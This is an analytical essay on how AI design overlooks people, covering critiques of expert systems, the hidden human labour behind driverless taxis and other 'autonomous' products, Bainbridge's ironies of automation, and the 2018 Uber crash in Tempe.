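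The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may involve no new technology. To jail fewer people before trial, for example, a court could presume that everyone charged with a nonviolent offence should be released until trial, without scoring them. A team that starts with a model and gradually takes more of its context into account will never consider this option. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest going through the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. Sometimes lawmakers have already made that decision, as in Pennsylvania, where they required a risk assessment for sentencing.

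These cases show how each mistake could do harm, but not how often designers make it. Selbst and colleagues also do not compare tools built on their advice with tools built without it. A score that follows this advice by taking account of one county's judges and bail rules is harder to reuse in the next county, and a small court may be unable to pay for its own.

Including people in a model doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood them, either. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares three areas of research that already consider people. Work on fair machine learning often represents them as groups with acceptance and error rates, and work on AI safety often represents them as holders of goals that a machine should match. Researchers on robots and self-driving cars put human behaviour into their equations, sometimes as a disturbance, as an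 aircraft designer might treat a gust of wind. For example, a self-driving car that wants to change lanes can predict what nearby drivers will do and fall back on a safety rule if they behave unexpectedly. That may be enough to avoid a collision, but it doesn't address what happens to traffic once many people use such cars, which Andrus and colleagues think needs more study.

### What Forsythe saw in the laboratories

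Anthropologists and sociologists had made similar criticisms of expert systems, an earlier kind of AI that became popular in the 1980s. These systems stored the knowledge of a specialist, such as a doctor, as a large set of formal rules, from which a program drew conclusions. To write the rules, knowledge engineers, usually graduate students, worked with an expert to slowly convert the expert's reasoning into steps a machine could follow. In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay on the history of computing, Roy notes that the intended users resisted these systems, although many performed very well technically.

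The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories. According to Roy's summary, she found that they thought of knowledge as something an expert has and a novice lacks, and assumed that all of it was in the expert's head. A social scientist would expect much of it to lie in how a workplace is organised and in habits the expert never puts into words. The engineers therefore relied on interviews and did not watch the expert work, so they recorded what experts believed they did. Most projects also used a single expert and took that person's knowledge to represent the whole field.

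Forsythe found the same omission in how the engineers described their own jobs. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reports that they left social and routine tasks out of what they called "work". They did not see themselves as interpreters either, although someone had to decide what an expert's answer meant before it could become a rule. Expert systems were known to perform well on the cases their rules covered and then fail abruptly on a case just outside them. The engineers called this falling off the knowledge cliff and considered it a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought their assumptions had helped to cause it. For example, a doctor who explains a diagnosis in an interview may never mention the brief conversation with a nurse that prompted it. An engineer who doesn't count such conversations as work is unlikely to ask about them, so the finished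 system will lack what the nurse knew.

Roy objects that Forsythe studied a narrow group. Other AI researchers were writing at the time about what any formal representation of knowledge must leave out. He suggests that the knowledge engineers equated knowledge with rules because their software accepted nothing else. If so, some of the blame shifts from the engineers' beliefs to their tools, but the system still leaves out the nurse.

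For *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), researchers watched maritime surveyors at work and concluded that even a few days of observation could have saved developers many hours. This is their own estimate, not the result of a controlled comparison. They found observation useful partly because experts have trouble explaining judgements that rest on instincts developed over years.

Machine-learning researchers still seem to use experts mainly as a source of facts. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) reviewed 96 publications on systems that experts or non-experts had helped to develop or evaluate. Of these, 38 (40%) gave no explicit criteria for including those people. A publication might mention medical experts, for example, without giving their specialty or how long they had practised. Only two publications reported that an expert had helped to decide what the system should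 do or how its algorithm should perform. Teams don't report every conversation, so experts may have had more influence than the publications show. But the review covered only projects that involved people at some stage, so the share in which experts help to make such decisions is probably lower across machine learning as a whole.

Developers who leave people out at the start sometimes notice the problem and correct it later. An ethnography published in *MIS Quarterly*, which the Inclusive Design Research Centre summarises, followed a team building a machine-learning system for hiring. The developers alternated between excluding experts' knowledge from the system and including it, and the ethnographers concluded that machine learning and human expertise depend on each other.

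### Why criticism had trouble getting in

Unlike Forsythe, who came to AI as an outsider, Agre (1997) described the field from within in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*. He had earned a doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 before becoming a social scientist, and he wanted to explain why his colleagues found some objections almost impossible to understand.

Much of Agre's explanation concerns words such as "planning". In AI the word had an exact technical meaning: a program assembles a sequence of steps, stores it and then carries it out. Researchers also applied the word to anything orderly or purposeful in human behaviour, so someone who doubted that people live by preparing and executing such sequences seemed to be denying that their behaviour had any order at all. The loose meaning made the technical idea seem to apply everywhere, and the exact meaning made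 it seem rigorous. The ambiguity misled the researchers themselves, who struggled to imagine alternatives, and Agre did not think anyone was using it to deceive.

Critics of the field's view of human activity were also expected to build something, because AI laboratories valued ideas for the working systems they led to. A better theory was supposed to produce a better program. Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, tried to meet this demand. Agre had spent a couple of years filling notebooks with details of chores such as washing the dishes, and he came to believe that AI should start from people's routine dealings with familiar surroundings, not from problem-solving inside the head. Pengi, a program written mostly by Chapman, applied this idea by playing a video game through moment-to-moment improvisation. But it viewed the whole game from above and had no body or position of its own,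 which brought back some of the assumptions the two students had hoped to escape. Colleagues could also describe any such program in the old terms, as having knowledge and following plans, and conclude that it contained nothing new.

Many objections on behalf of the people around an AI system cannot be expressed as a better program. Whichever algorithm a hospital buys, a ward may still depend on a nurse who notices that a patient looks worse than the monitor indicates. In a laboratory that recognises only working programs as arguments, nobody has an obvious way to point this out.

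Agre acknowledges that his evidence is one person's memory of a career. His experience was not unique, since Malik and Malik (2021), in *Critical Technical Awakenings*, discuss other computer scientists who describe "waking up" from a narrow technical approach. However, researchers who never felt confined have less reason to write such an essay, so the collection cannot show how common the experience is. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, finds Agre's lasting value more in pushing technical researchers to reflect on what they do than in the alternative AI he tried to create. The demand that ideas work as programs frustrated Agre, but it also has some value, because a program that fails to run exposes a bad idea faster than most arguments can. Agre also thought that building things was an important way to learn about the world.

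### Autonomy as the goal

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) trace the neglect of people to the published goals of the leading laboratories. OpenAI's mission statement, for instance, refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that if success means independence from people, every person who takes part makes the achievement look smaller. A laboratory can present its system as more autonomous by putting more resources into the machine and involving fewer people in creating it.

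Siddarth and colleagues think that the usual way of measuring progress has a similar effect. Researchers often compare a machine with a person on the same task. To do this, they usually have to redefine the task in terms a computer can handle, and they often leave out much of what people brought to it. Siddarth and colleagues give an example from the nineteenth century, when Charles Babbage invented calculating machines to replace human "computers". Employers had already divided calculation into such simple steps that, as Babbage observed, the best of these workers knew the least mathematics. His machines could compete with them because the job no longer required much thought. The machines did not replace the mathematicians and astronomers who had done such calculations by hand a century earlier.

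A contest between person and machine also doesn't measure the value of tools that help people do something new. Video conferencing, for example, doesn't imitate any human ability, so a test of human parity would have nothing to score.

Mission statements are weak evidence about what engineers overlook from day to day. DeepMind, a laboratory whose goals Siddarth and colleagues criticise, built AlphaFold, one of the best tools they mention. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins and so adds to what medical scientists can do. Their warning that pursuing human parity would probably lead to brittle technology also looks weaker than it did in 2021, since general-purpose models have become good at many kinds of work. But that success doesn't refute their point about attention, because the better a model performs by itself, the less reason its makers may see to study the people who use it.

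### The case for leaving people out

Engineers can reply that leaving things out is how they solve problems. Selbst and colleagues agree that abstraction is essential to computer science and credit it with the spread of machine learning to so many fields. When a researcher finds a better way to sort cases into two classes, doctors, banks and astronomers can all benefit because the method doesn't have the habits of one bank's loan officers built into it.

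This reply has some historical support. Expert systems were built around what particular people knew, and general methods that learn from large amounts of data have since outdone hand-written rules on a wide range of tasks. Forsythe's readers might answer that the rules were poor because the engineers had interviewed experts without watching them work. Better observation would probably have improved the rules, but it is hard to believe they would have kept up with the general methods. Today's language models can write code, translate and answer medical questions, and their makers did not develop these abilities by interviewing specialists one at a time.

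The reply is strongest for a problem like AlphaFold's. A protein folds the same way no matter who studies it, so the designers could leave biologists out of the model without making its predictions worse. A court is different because the judge reads the prediction and then acts on it. When people's reactions help to produce the result, a model that leaves them out predicts something other than what the court wants to know. More data or a better learning method will not fix this if the data contain no record of how judges respond.

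The success of general methods is also better evidence of how to build a model than of what a buyer can expect from it. A researcher can improve a classifier without involving judges, but a company that sells it to courts as fair is making a claim about judges, whether or not it has studied them. Dividing software into modules makes it easy to miss the shift from claims about the classifier to claims about judges. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's 2025 literature review, lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible AI, along with the perception that technology is neutral. The team that makes the model can treat the courtroom as the customer's business, while the customer assumes that the team has already dealt with fairness.

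Selbst and colleagues ask researchers who work far from any application to at least state the setting in which their results hold, even if they never study a courthouse themselves. For the risk score in the calculation above, that would mean telling the court that the two groups will have equal release rates if judges follow every recommendation, and that nobody has tested what happens if they don't.

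## The human work inside systems described as autonomous

A company that runs an AI product still has to hire the people its engineers may leave out of a diagram. Staffing figures, shift patterns and accident reports are therefore a way to test the claim that AI systems described as autonomous depend on people.

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), the historian of technology David Mindell argued that autonomy moves human involvement to other places and times instead of ending it. Johnson and Verdicchio cite his examples of machines that explore the deep sea and space, far from the people who direct them. Driverless taxis follow the same pattern. A cab driver decides on the spot what to do about a stopped school bus. With a driverless taxi, somebody may have labelled pictures of school buses years before, and somebody else may settle a doubtful case from another state. But work can also shrink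 as it moves, and we cannot determine from Mindell's argument how much remains.

### Producing and rating data

The human work begins with preparing the examples from which a model learns. Developers need this work whenever a model has to recognise or do something new. Brown reports in *The hidden work created by artificial intelligence programs* on a talk by Saiph Savage, then head of a civic-technology lab at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. Savage described people who label images, transcribe audio and flag violent content, often for less than the minimum wage. Users of the finished product rarely know about them. Workers also rate chatbots' answers, and developers train the models to give more of the kind the workers preferred. Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that ChatGPT relied on contract workers who often earned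 as little as $15 an hour without benefits.

Whether a driverless taxi counts as relying on the people who label its training data depends on the period tested. A finished model can get the taxi across town with no labellers at work. Over several years it would probably do worse without them, because roads and vehicles change.

### How a driverless taxi gets help

Other work happens while the car is on the road. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles about remote assistance, in which a person somewhere else advises the vehicle's software. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the remote specialist only advises Aurora's driverless trucks, and that a truck should still be able to pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers.

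Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, described the process in more detail in its own letter to Markey. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent certified for that type of question, even if it could continue without help. Some agents check whether a car is empty or clean, while others suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. It can also reject the reply. The exchange takes seconds, and the agent then waits for a request from another car. Nobody watches a single car for its whole trip, and passengers normally notice nothing.

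Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake, but if a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to move it on to the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo wrote that nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla's remote operators have more control. As a last resort, they can take over a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph.

### How many cars per person

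Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reports. Only the American staff deal with collisions and the police.

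The ratio depends heavily on what is counted. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they average 20 mph, only about 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, and the rest are parked, charging or waiting. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes at least 294 people working 40-hour weeks.

| Measure | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the fleet per agent on duty | 43 | None |
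| Moving vehicles per agent on duty | About 17 | Average speed of 20 mph |
| Vehicles in the fleet per agent employed | About 10 | 40-hour week, no holidays |
| Agent time per ride, including waiting | 1.8 minutes | 70 agents on duty at all hours |

Even the less favorable figures show that people in the Philippines are not driving Waymo's cars. Each agent would have to drive 17 cars at once. They would also have only 1.8 minutes per ride to drive about ten miles, including the miles the car travels empty.

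The figures do not show how often the cars need help, because agents may be busy all day or mostly idle. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, notes that all seven companies refused to disclose this. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen but gave no number. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. The drop shows that the cars have become better at getting round obstacles, but because the total number of interactions is unknown, they could still be requesting help as often as before for other reasons. Motional also wrote that route plans reviewed by its agents can become training data. The agents are then also doing data work, which is partly meant to reduce the need for their help.

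### Wrong answers and late ones

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

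Markey's office cites this case against the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is more believable when the car's own sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the path an agent suggests. The sensors are less useful against a wrong answer about what a bus's lights mean, because uncertainty about those lights prompted the request. Markey's office also asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence, as Waymo's overseas staff may. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain this mistake.

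Late answers from human agents also cause trouble. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests piled up, and the delays added to the congestion. More than 60 stranded Waymos had to be moved, including some that were blocking emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

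A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars send a question at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seventy agents can give 140 answers a minute, so the last car waits about seven minutes, probably in a junction. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble in San Francisco looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Stanford CIS, a law school technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone had to work out which to free first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw a need to regulate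 remote assistance.

Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. If it works, the cars will need less human help in the next blackout.

Waymo also recalled vehicles in May 2026 after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio, and by October it said it had fixed the fault, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). On 4 July, fireworks and traffic jams disrupted its cars in San Francisco, and many ran out of charge. In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on its freeways after incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links such problems to the company's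 expansion to 15 American cities. Without a rate per mile, though, more incidents may only mean that the cars are driving more.

### Cleaning, charging and recovery

Waymo told Markey that its 70 agents are a small part of the staff who keep its fleet running. It also relies on mechanics, electricians, security guards, professional drivers who test the technology, and people who get the cars ready for passengers. A flat battery, a fault or a dirty seat creates work for them that passengers often don't see.

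Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed an anonymous contract worker from Waymo's San Francisco depots. Guillaud (2026) draws on that interview in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* to describe people who update, clean and retrieve the cars. Some of the cleaning is needed because, as King (2026) points out in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, nobody is in the car to deter passengers from soiling it. Reist's magazine is openly hostile to Waymo, but the company's own list of jobs also includes getting the cars ready for passengers.

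Some of the work falls to people whom Waymo does not employ. When passengers leave a door open, robotaxi operators pay gig workers nearby to close it. When a passenger falls asleep, a remote assistant speaks over the car's speakers and checks the interior cameras. If the passenger does not stir, company rules often require a call to 911. The Los Angeles Times reports that Austin's emergency services recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Dispatchers have to treat the call as a possible heart attack if the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, but only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considers such work a large public subsidy to the companies.

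Remote staff also have to do what a driver would do after a crash. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Not all of this work is due to autonomy, since ordinary taxis also need cleaning, fuel and repairs. But a cab driver can also shut the door, wipe the seat and wake a sleeping passenger. Automating the driving left these other tasks to several different people, much as the longwall method split up the work of the old mining groups. The number of cars per remote agent can therefore rise while firefighters and depot workers get more to do.

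### Making room for the machine

A machine that does its task well may still need people to fit it into a workplace. Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University's hospitals, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its introduction and found that nurses had to work out good ways of telling doctors about the risk scores, which disrupted how the two groups usually communicated. The nurses also had to fit the scores into the emergency department's routines. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work". Brown reports Elish as saying that the need for this work had not occurred to the developers, although it proved essential. Each new score requires some of it, and patients are unlikely to notice.

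Elish also credits Sepsis Watch with dramatically better results for patients, so the nurses' work is not evidence that the program failed. But another hospital that adopted the program without planning for that work might not get the same results.

Cities do similar work for driverless cars. By December 2025 Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles. The fire chief of a Phoenix suburb wants the companies to agree on one procedure for immobilising a car, opening its doors and reaching a remote assistant, so that crews don't have to guess. Texas now requires operators to draw up emergency plans with local police. Most of this work happens when a service arrives in a city or after something has gone wrong.

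### Occasional help and hidden staff

Waymo often appears in lists of AI products that turned out to have people behind them. Sims first wrote that its cars switched control to remote drivers and later corrected the article, but the headline still makes the cars sound like a trick. The other products in the article are different. Presto Automation sold a supposedly autonomous system for taking orders at fast-food drive-throughs, but workers in the Philippines oversaw most of the orders. At an event in late 2024, Tesla showed humanoid robots that still relied on people. In a widely shared video, one of its robots fell over after copying its remote operator taking off a headset.

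A robot that copies one person's movements needs that person the whole time it is working. This can be useful if the work is somewhere dangerous or far away, but it saves no labour.

One way to tell such cases apart is to ask what would happen if the remote staff left for an hour. A robot that copies its operator would stop. Presto's restaurants would have had nobody overseeing most of their orders. Waymo's cars would carry on until they met something they could not resolve, and then some would block the road, as they did in San Francisco. By this test, people were quietly doing the job in Presto's system and in the Tesla robots, at least as the robots were shown, while Waymo's remote staff provide occasional help. Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, which had no tills, are harder to classify. Workers in India monitored the customers, and the classification depends on whether they settled most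 of the purchases or only checked a few.

Tesla's robotaxis are also harder to classify. Remote operators may drive them, but only slowly and as a last resort. Sims wrote in February 2026 that the cars still had human monitors inside. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 vehicles in May to more than 1,500 in November. Tesla did not tell Markey how many remote operators it has, so outsiders cannot calculate the ratio of operators to cars.

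Defenders of the technology see a small remote staff as good news. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the figure of 70 people for 3,000 cars as crucial to whether the business can grow. This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks that having any remote agents makes the automation a fraud. Successful automation usually reduces the number of people per machine long before it removes the last one, and a lift is still automatic if a person answers its emergency telephone.

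It is a weaker answer to the dependence claim, which can be true even if few people are involved. Many rides may need no remote help, though nobody outside the companies can check. But a fleet could not offer a normal service for long without people to charge, clean and repair the cars, and Waymo confirms that it employs them. Mindell's argument also fits this case well, at least as a description of where the work has gone.

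There is not yet good public evidence of how fast the ratio is falling. Guillaud, citing a *New York Times* investigation, gives a figure of 1.5 workers per taxi for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo's. This may not be comparable with Waymo's figure of one agent per 43 cars, because it seems to cover operations staff in general, while Waymo's covers only remote agents on duty.

Waymo's growth should provide a better test. The company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Stumpf expects it to need more remote staff too. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 agents on duty. If 70 were still enough, each would cover nearly 290 cars. The comparison would be much more informative if Waymo also published how many people work in its depots and how often its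 cars send requests for help.

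## What happens to people who are left to supervise

Waymo's remote agents answer questions that a car's software sends them. Many other people who work with automated machines have a harder job, because they watch a machine that is usually right and have to notice for themselves when it goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why people do this badly in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft.

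### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to replace them. The designer automates the tasks he knows how to automate and leaves the operator with the rest, which is usually watching the automatic controls and taking over if they fail. Nobody has picked these tasks because they suit a person or fit together.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An operator who runs a plant by hand learns to bring it to a new setting with a few small adjustments. After months of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct repeatedly. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people remember best what they use often. The operators of the first automated plants had learned their skills on manual ones, but Bainbridge warned that the next generation would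 not have that experience.

Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that those who controlled a plant by hand would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who has to step in suddenly gets no such preparation. Paying attention throughout the shift does not solve this, because experiments have shown that even well-motivated people cannot keep watching a display for much longer than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

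The operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. This takes more skill and more time to think than normal running does, yet the operator is out of practice and suddenly busy. If the designer installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

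Automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if its operators become much worse at preventing accidents. Suppose a manual plant has ten dangerous faults a year and its operators catch nine. After automation it has one a year, and the out-of-practice operators catch only half of those. Accidents fall from one a year to one every two years. Bainbridge explains why a person is a weaker backup than the designer expects, but how much that matters depends on how often a person has to step in.

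In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the terms misuse, disuse and abuse for three ways people go wrong with automation. Operators misuse automation when they rely on it too much, and disuse it when they neglect it, often after too many false alarms. Designers and managers abuse it when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. This is very close to sociotechnical blindness in design. Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse could lead to misuse and disuse, so an operator who stops watching may be responding to a badly designed job.

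### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

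| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the software treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classes Herzberg as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
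| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle again, now directly in the SUV's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 after impact | Vasquez brakes |

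Uber's software predicted an object's path from its classification and earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions whenever the classification changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. As a result, Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, appeared in the data as a series of new objects, several of them motionless. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing the road among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

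Uber had designed its car to rely on the person in the driver's seat in emergencies. Because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, the software waited one second whenever avoiding a crash required hard braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid a crash within Uber's braking limits after the delay, it would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, leaving the operator to brake hard enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

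The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was roughly 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. At the braking force police measured on that road, it needed about 68 feet to stop. Full braking at that instant might just have saved her, but no person could have reacted in time. When the alarm sounded one second later, the SUV was about 12 feet away.

The Volvo came with emergency braking, which Uber's engineers had disabled whenever their software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how Herzberg walked. The braking would have avoided her in 17 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British test centre also drove a real Volvo at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

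Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking because its own radar used the same frequencies as the Volvo's, and because the brake system wasn't designed to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radar and worked out with Volvo which commands should take priority. Uber could have fixed these problems before the crash, but it relied on Vasquez instead.

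### One person, watching

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to Herzberg and avoid the crash, according to the NTSB. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same piece of road during her first lap of the route.

The NTSB called this a deliberate distraction, but also a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely because it seldom fails. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. The experiments behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit involved people who were trying to watch, whereas someone streaming a show has at least partly stopped trying. The crash is therefore better evidence that a company should expect people to find something else to do during such a job than that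 attention fails despite effort. Vasquez had already covered the route 73 times with the software driving.

Uber had evidence of this too. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, although their supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the in-car cameras. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award a few months earlier.

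Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a second person, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this job and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had someone in the next seat to spot hazards or object if the driver used a phone.

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. The company used motorised dummies to train operators for people crossing in the middle of the road, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. Yet the software's design included no goal for a person crossing there.

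The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light regulation.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County, took over the case because Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. She returned the file after finding no basis for charging the company, but did not give her reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

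In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at work messages on another. They also argued that an accident was bound to happen once Uber had left her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

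### Causes outside the car

That described her duty fairly, but it does not explain why so much depended on her doing it. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalysed the crash using 48 official, company and press reports. He grouped its causes as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural, and examined how they reinforced one another.

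Macrae finds a cultural belief at Uber that a person can reliably watch a machine for long periods, which he calls "presumptive reliability". He also finds that the car was structurally dependent on somebody watching it that way to be safe, which he calls "vigilance dependencies". The belief made the design seem reasonable and checks on the operators seem unnecessary. Uber had no safety specialists, so it was nobody's job to question the belief. An investigator who looked only at the braking software, or only at staff discipline, could miss the connection between the belief and the design.

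Macrae also reports pressures that the NTSB report does not explore. According to press accounts, managers wanted to increase the number of miles the cars drove themselves, which encouraged them to put one operator in each car instead of two. They also set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later Uber removed emergency braking from the software. If those accounts are right, Uber made its cars more comfortable for future passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. But the accounts rely partly on unnamed employees, and the order of events does not show that the target caused the change.

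Vasquez last took over about halfway through the trip, after a warning from the system, which did not prompt her again until the final alarm 19 minutes later. That long gap is consistent with the explanation from complacency, since people usually become complacent about machines that rarely fail. One of the press figures seems to contradict this explanation, because operators reportedly had to intervene every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash, but that figure covers Uber's test driving in general.

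Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, group the Tempe crash with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Their title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, which argued that manufacturers blamed drivers for deaths that better design could have prevented. They think AI developers have not learned, among other lessons, that a system can fail even when all its parts work as specified. Much of the Tempe crash fits this description. The software recorded no sensor or system faults, and the one-second delay and the decision not to brake both worked as Uber intended, so the braking software would have passed a test against its specification.

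Another lesson from Kroll and colleagues is about designers who pass a difficult decision to the user and call this human oversight. Their example is a medical chatbot that recommends drugs that are dangerous together. If a nurse's job now includes checking the chatbot's advice, the hospital can blame the nurse for missing the error and never ask whether the chatbot was suitable.

Like other accident analyses, these readings cannot show which conditions raise the risk of a disaster, or by how much. Macrae's categories come from the same crash that they explain, and he calls them provisional. Rushed schedules and a reluctance to hear bad news are probably also common in companies that never have a disaster. Measuring the effect of such conditions would require comparing Uber with other firms that tested similar cars. The system-level reading does provide a longer list of things to change.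 Replacing Vasquez with a more diligent operator would have left Uber's next test car with the same braking rules and still no second operator in the passenger seat.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of a highly automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator may take the moral and legal blame, despite having had only limited power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation. This is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap, where there is nobody to fairly blame.

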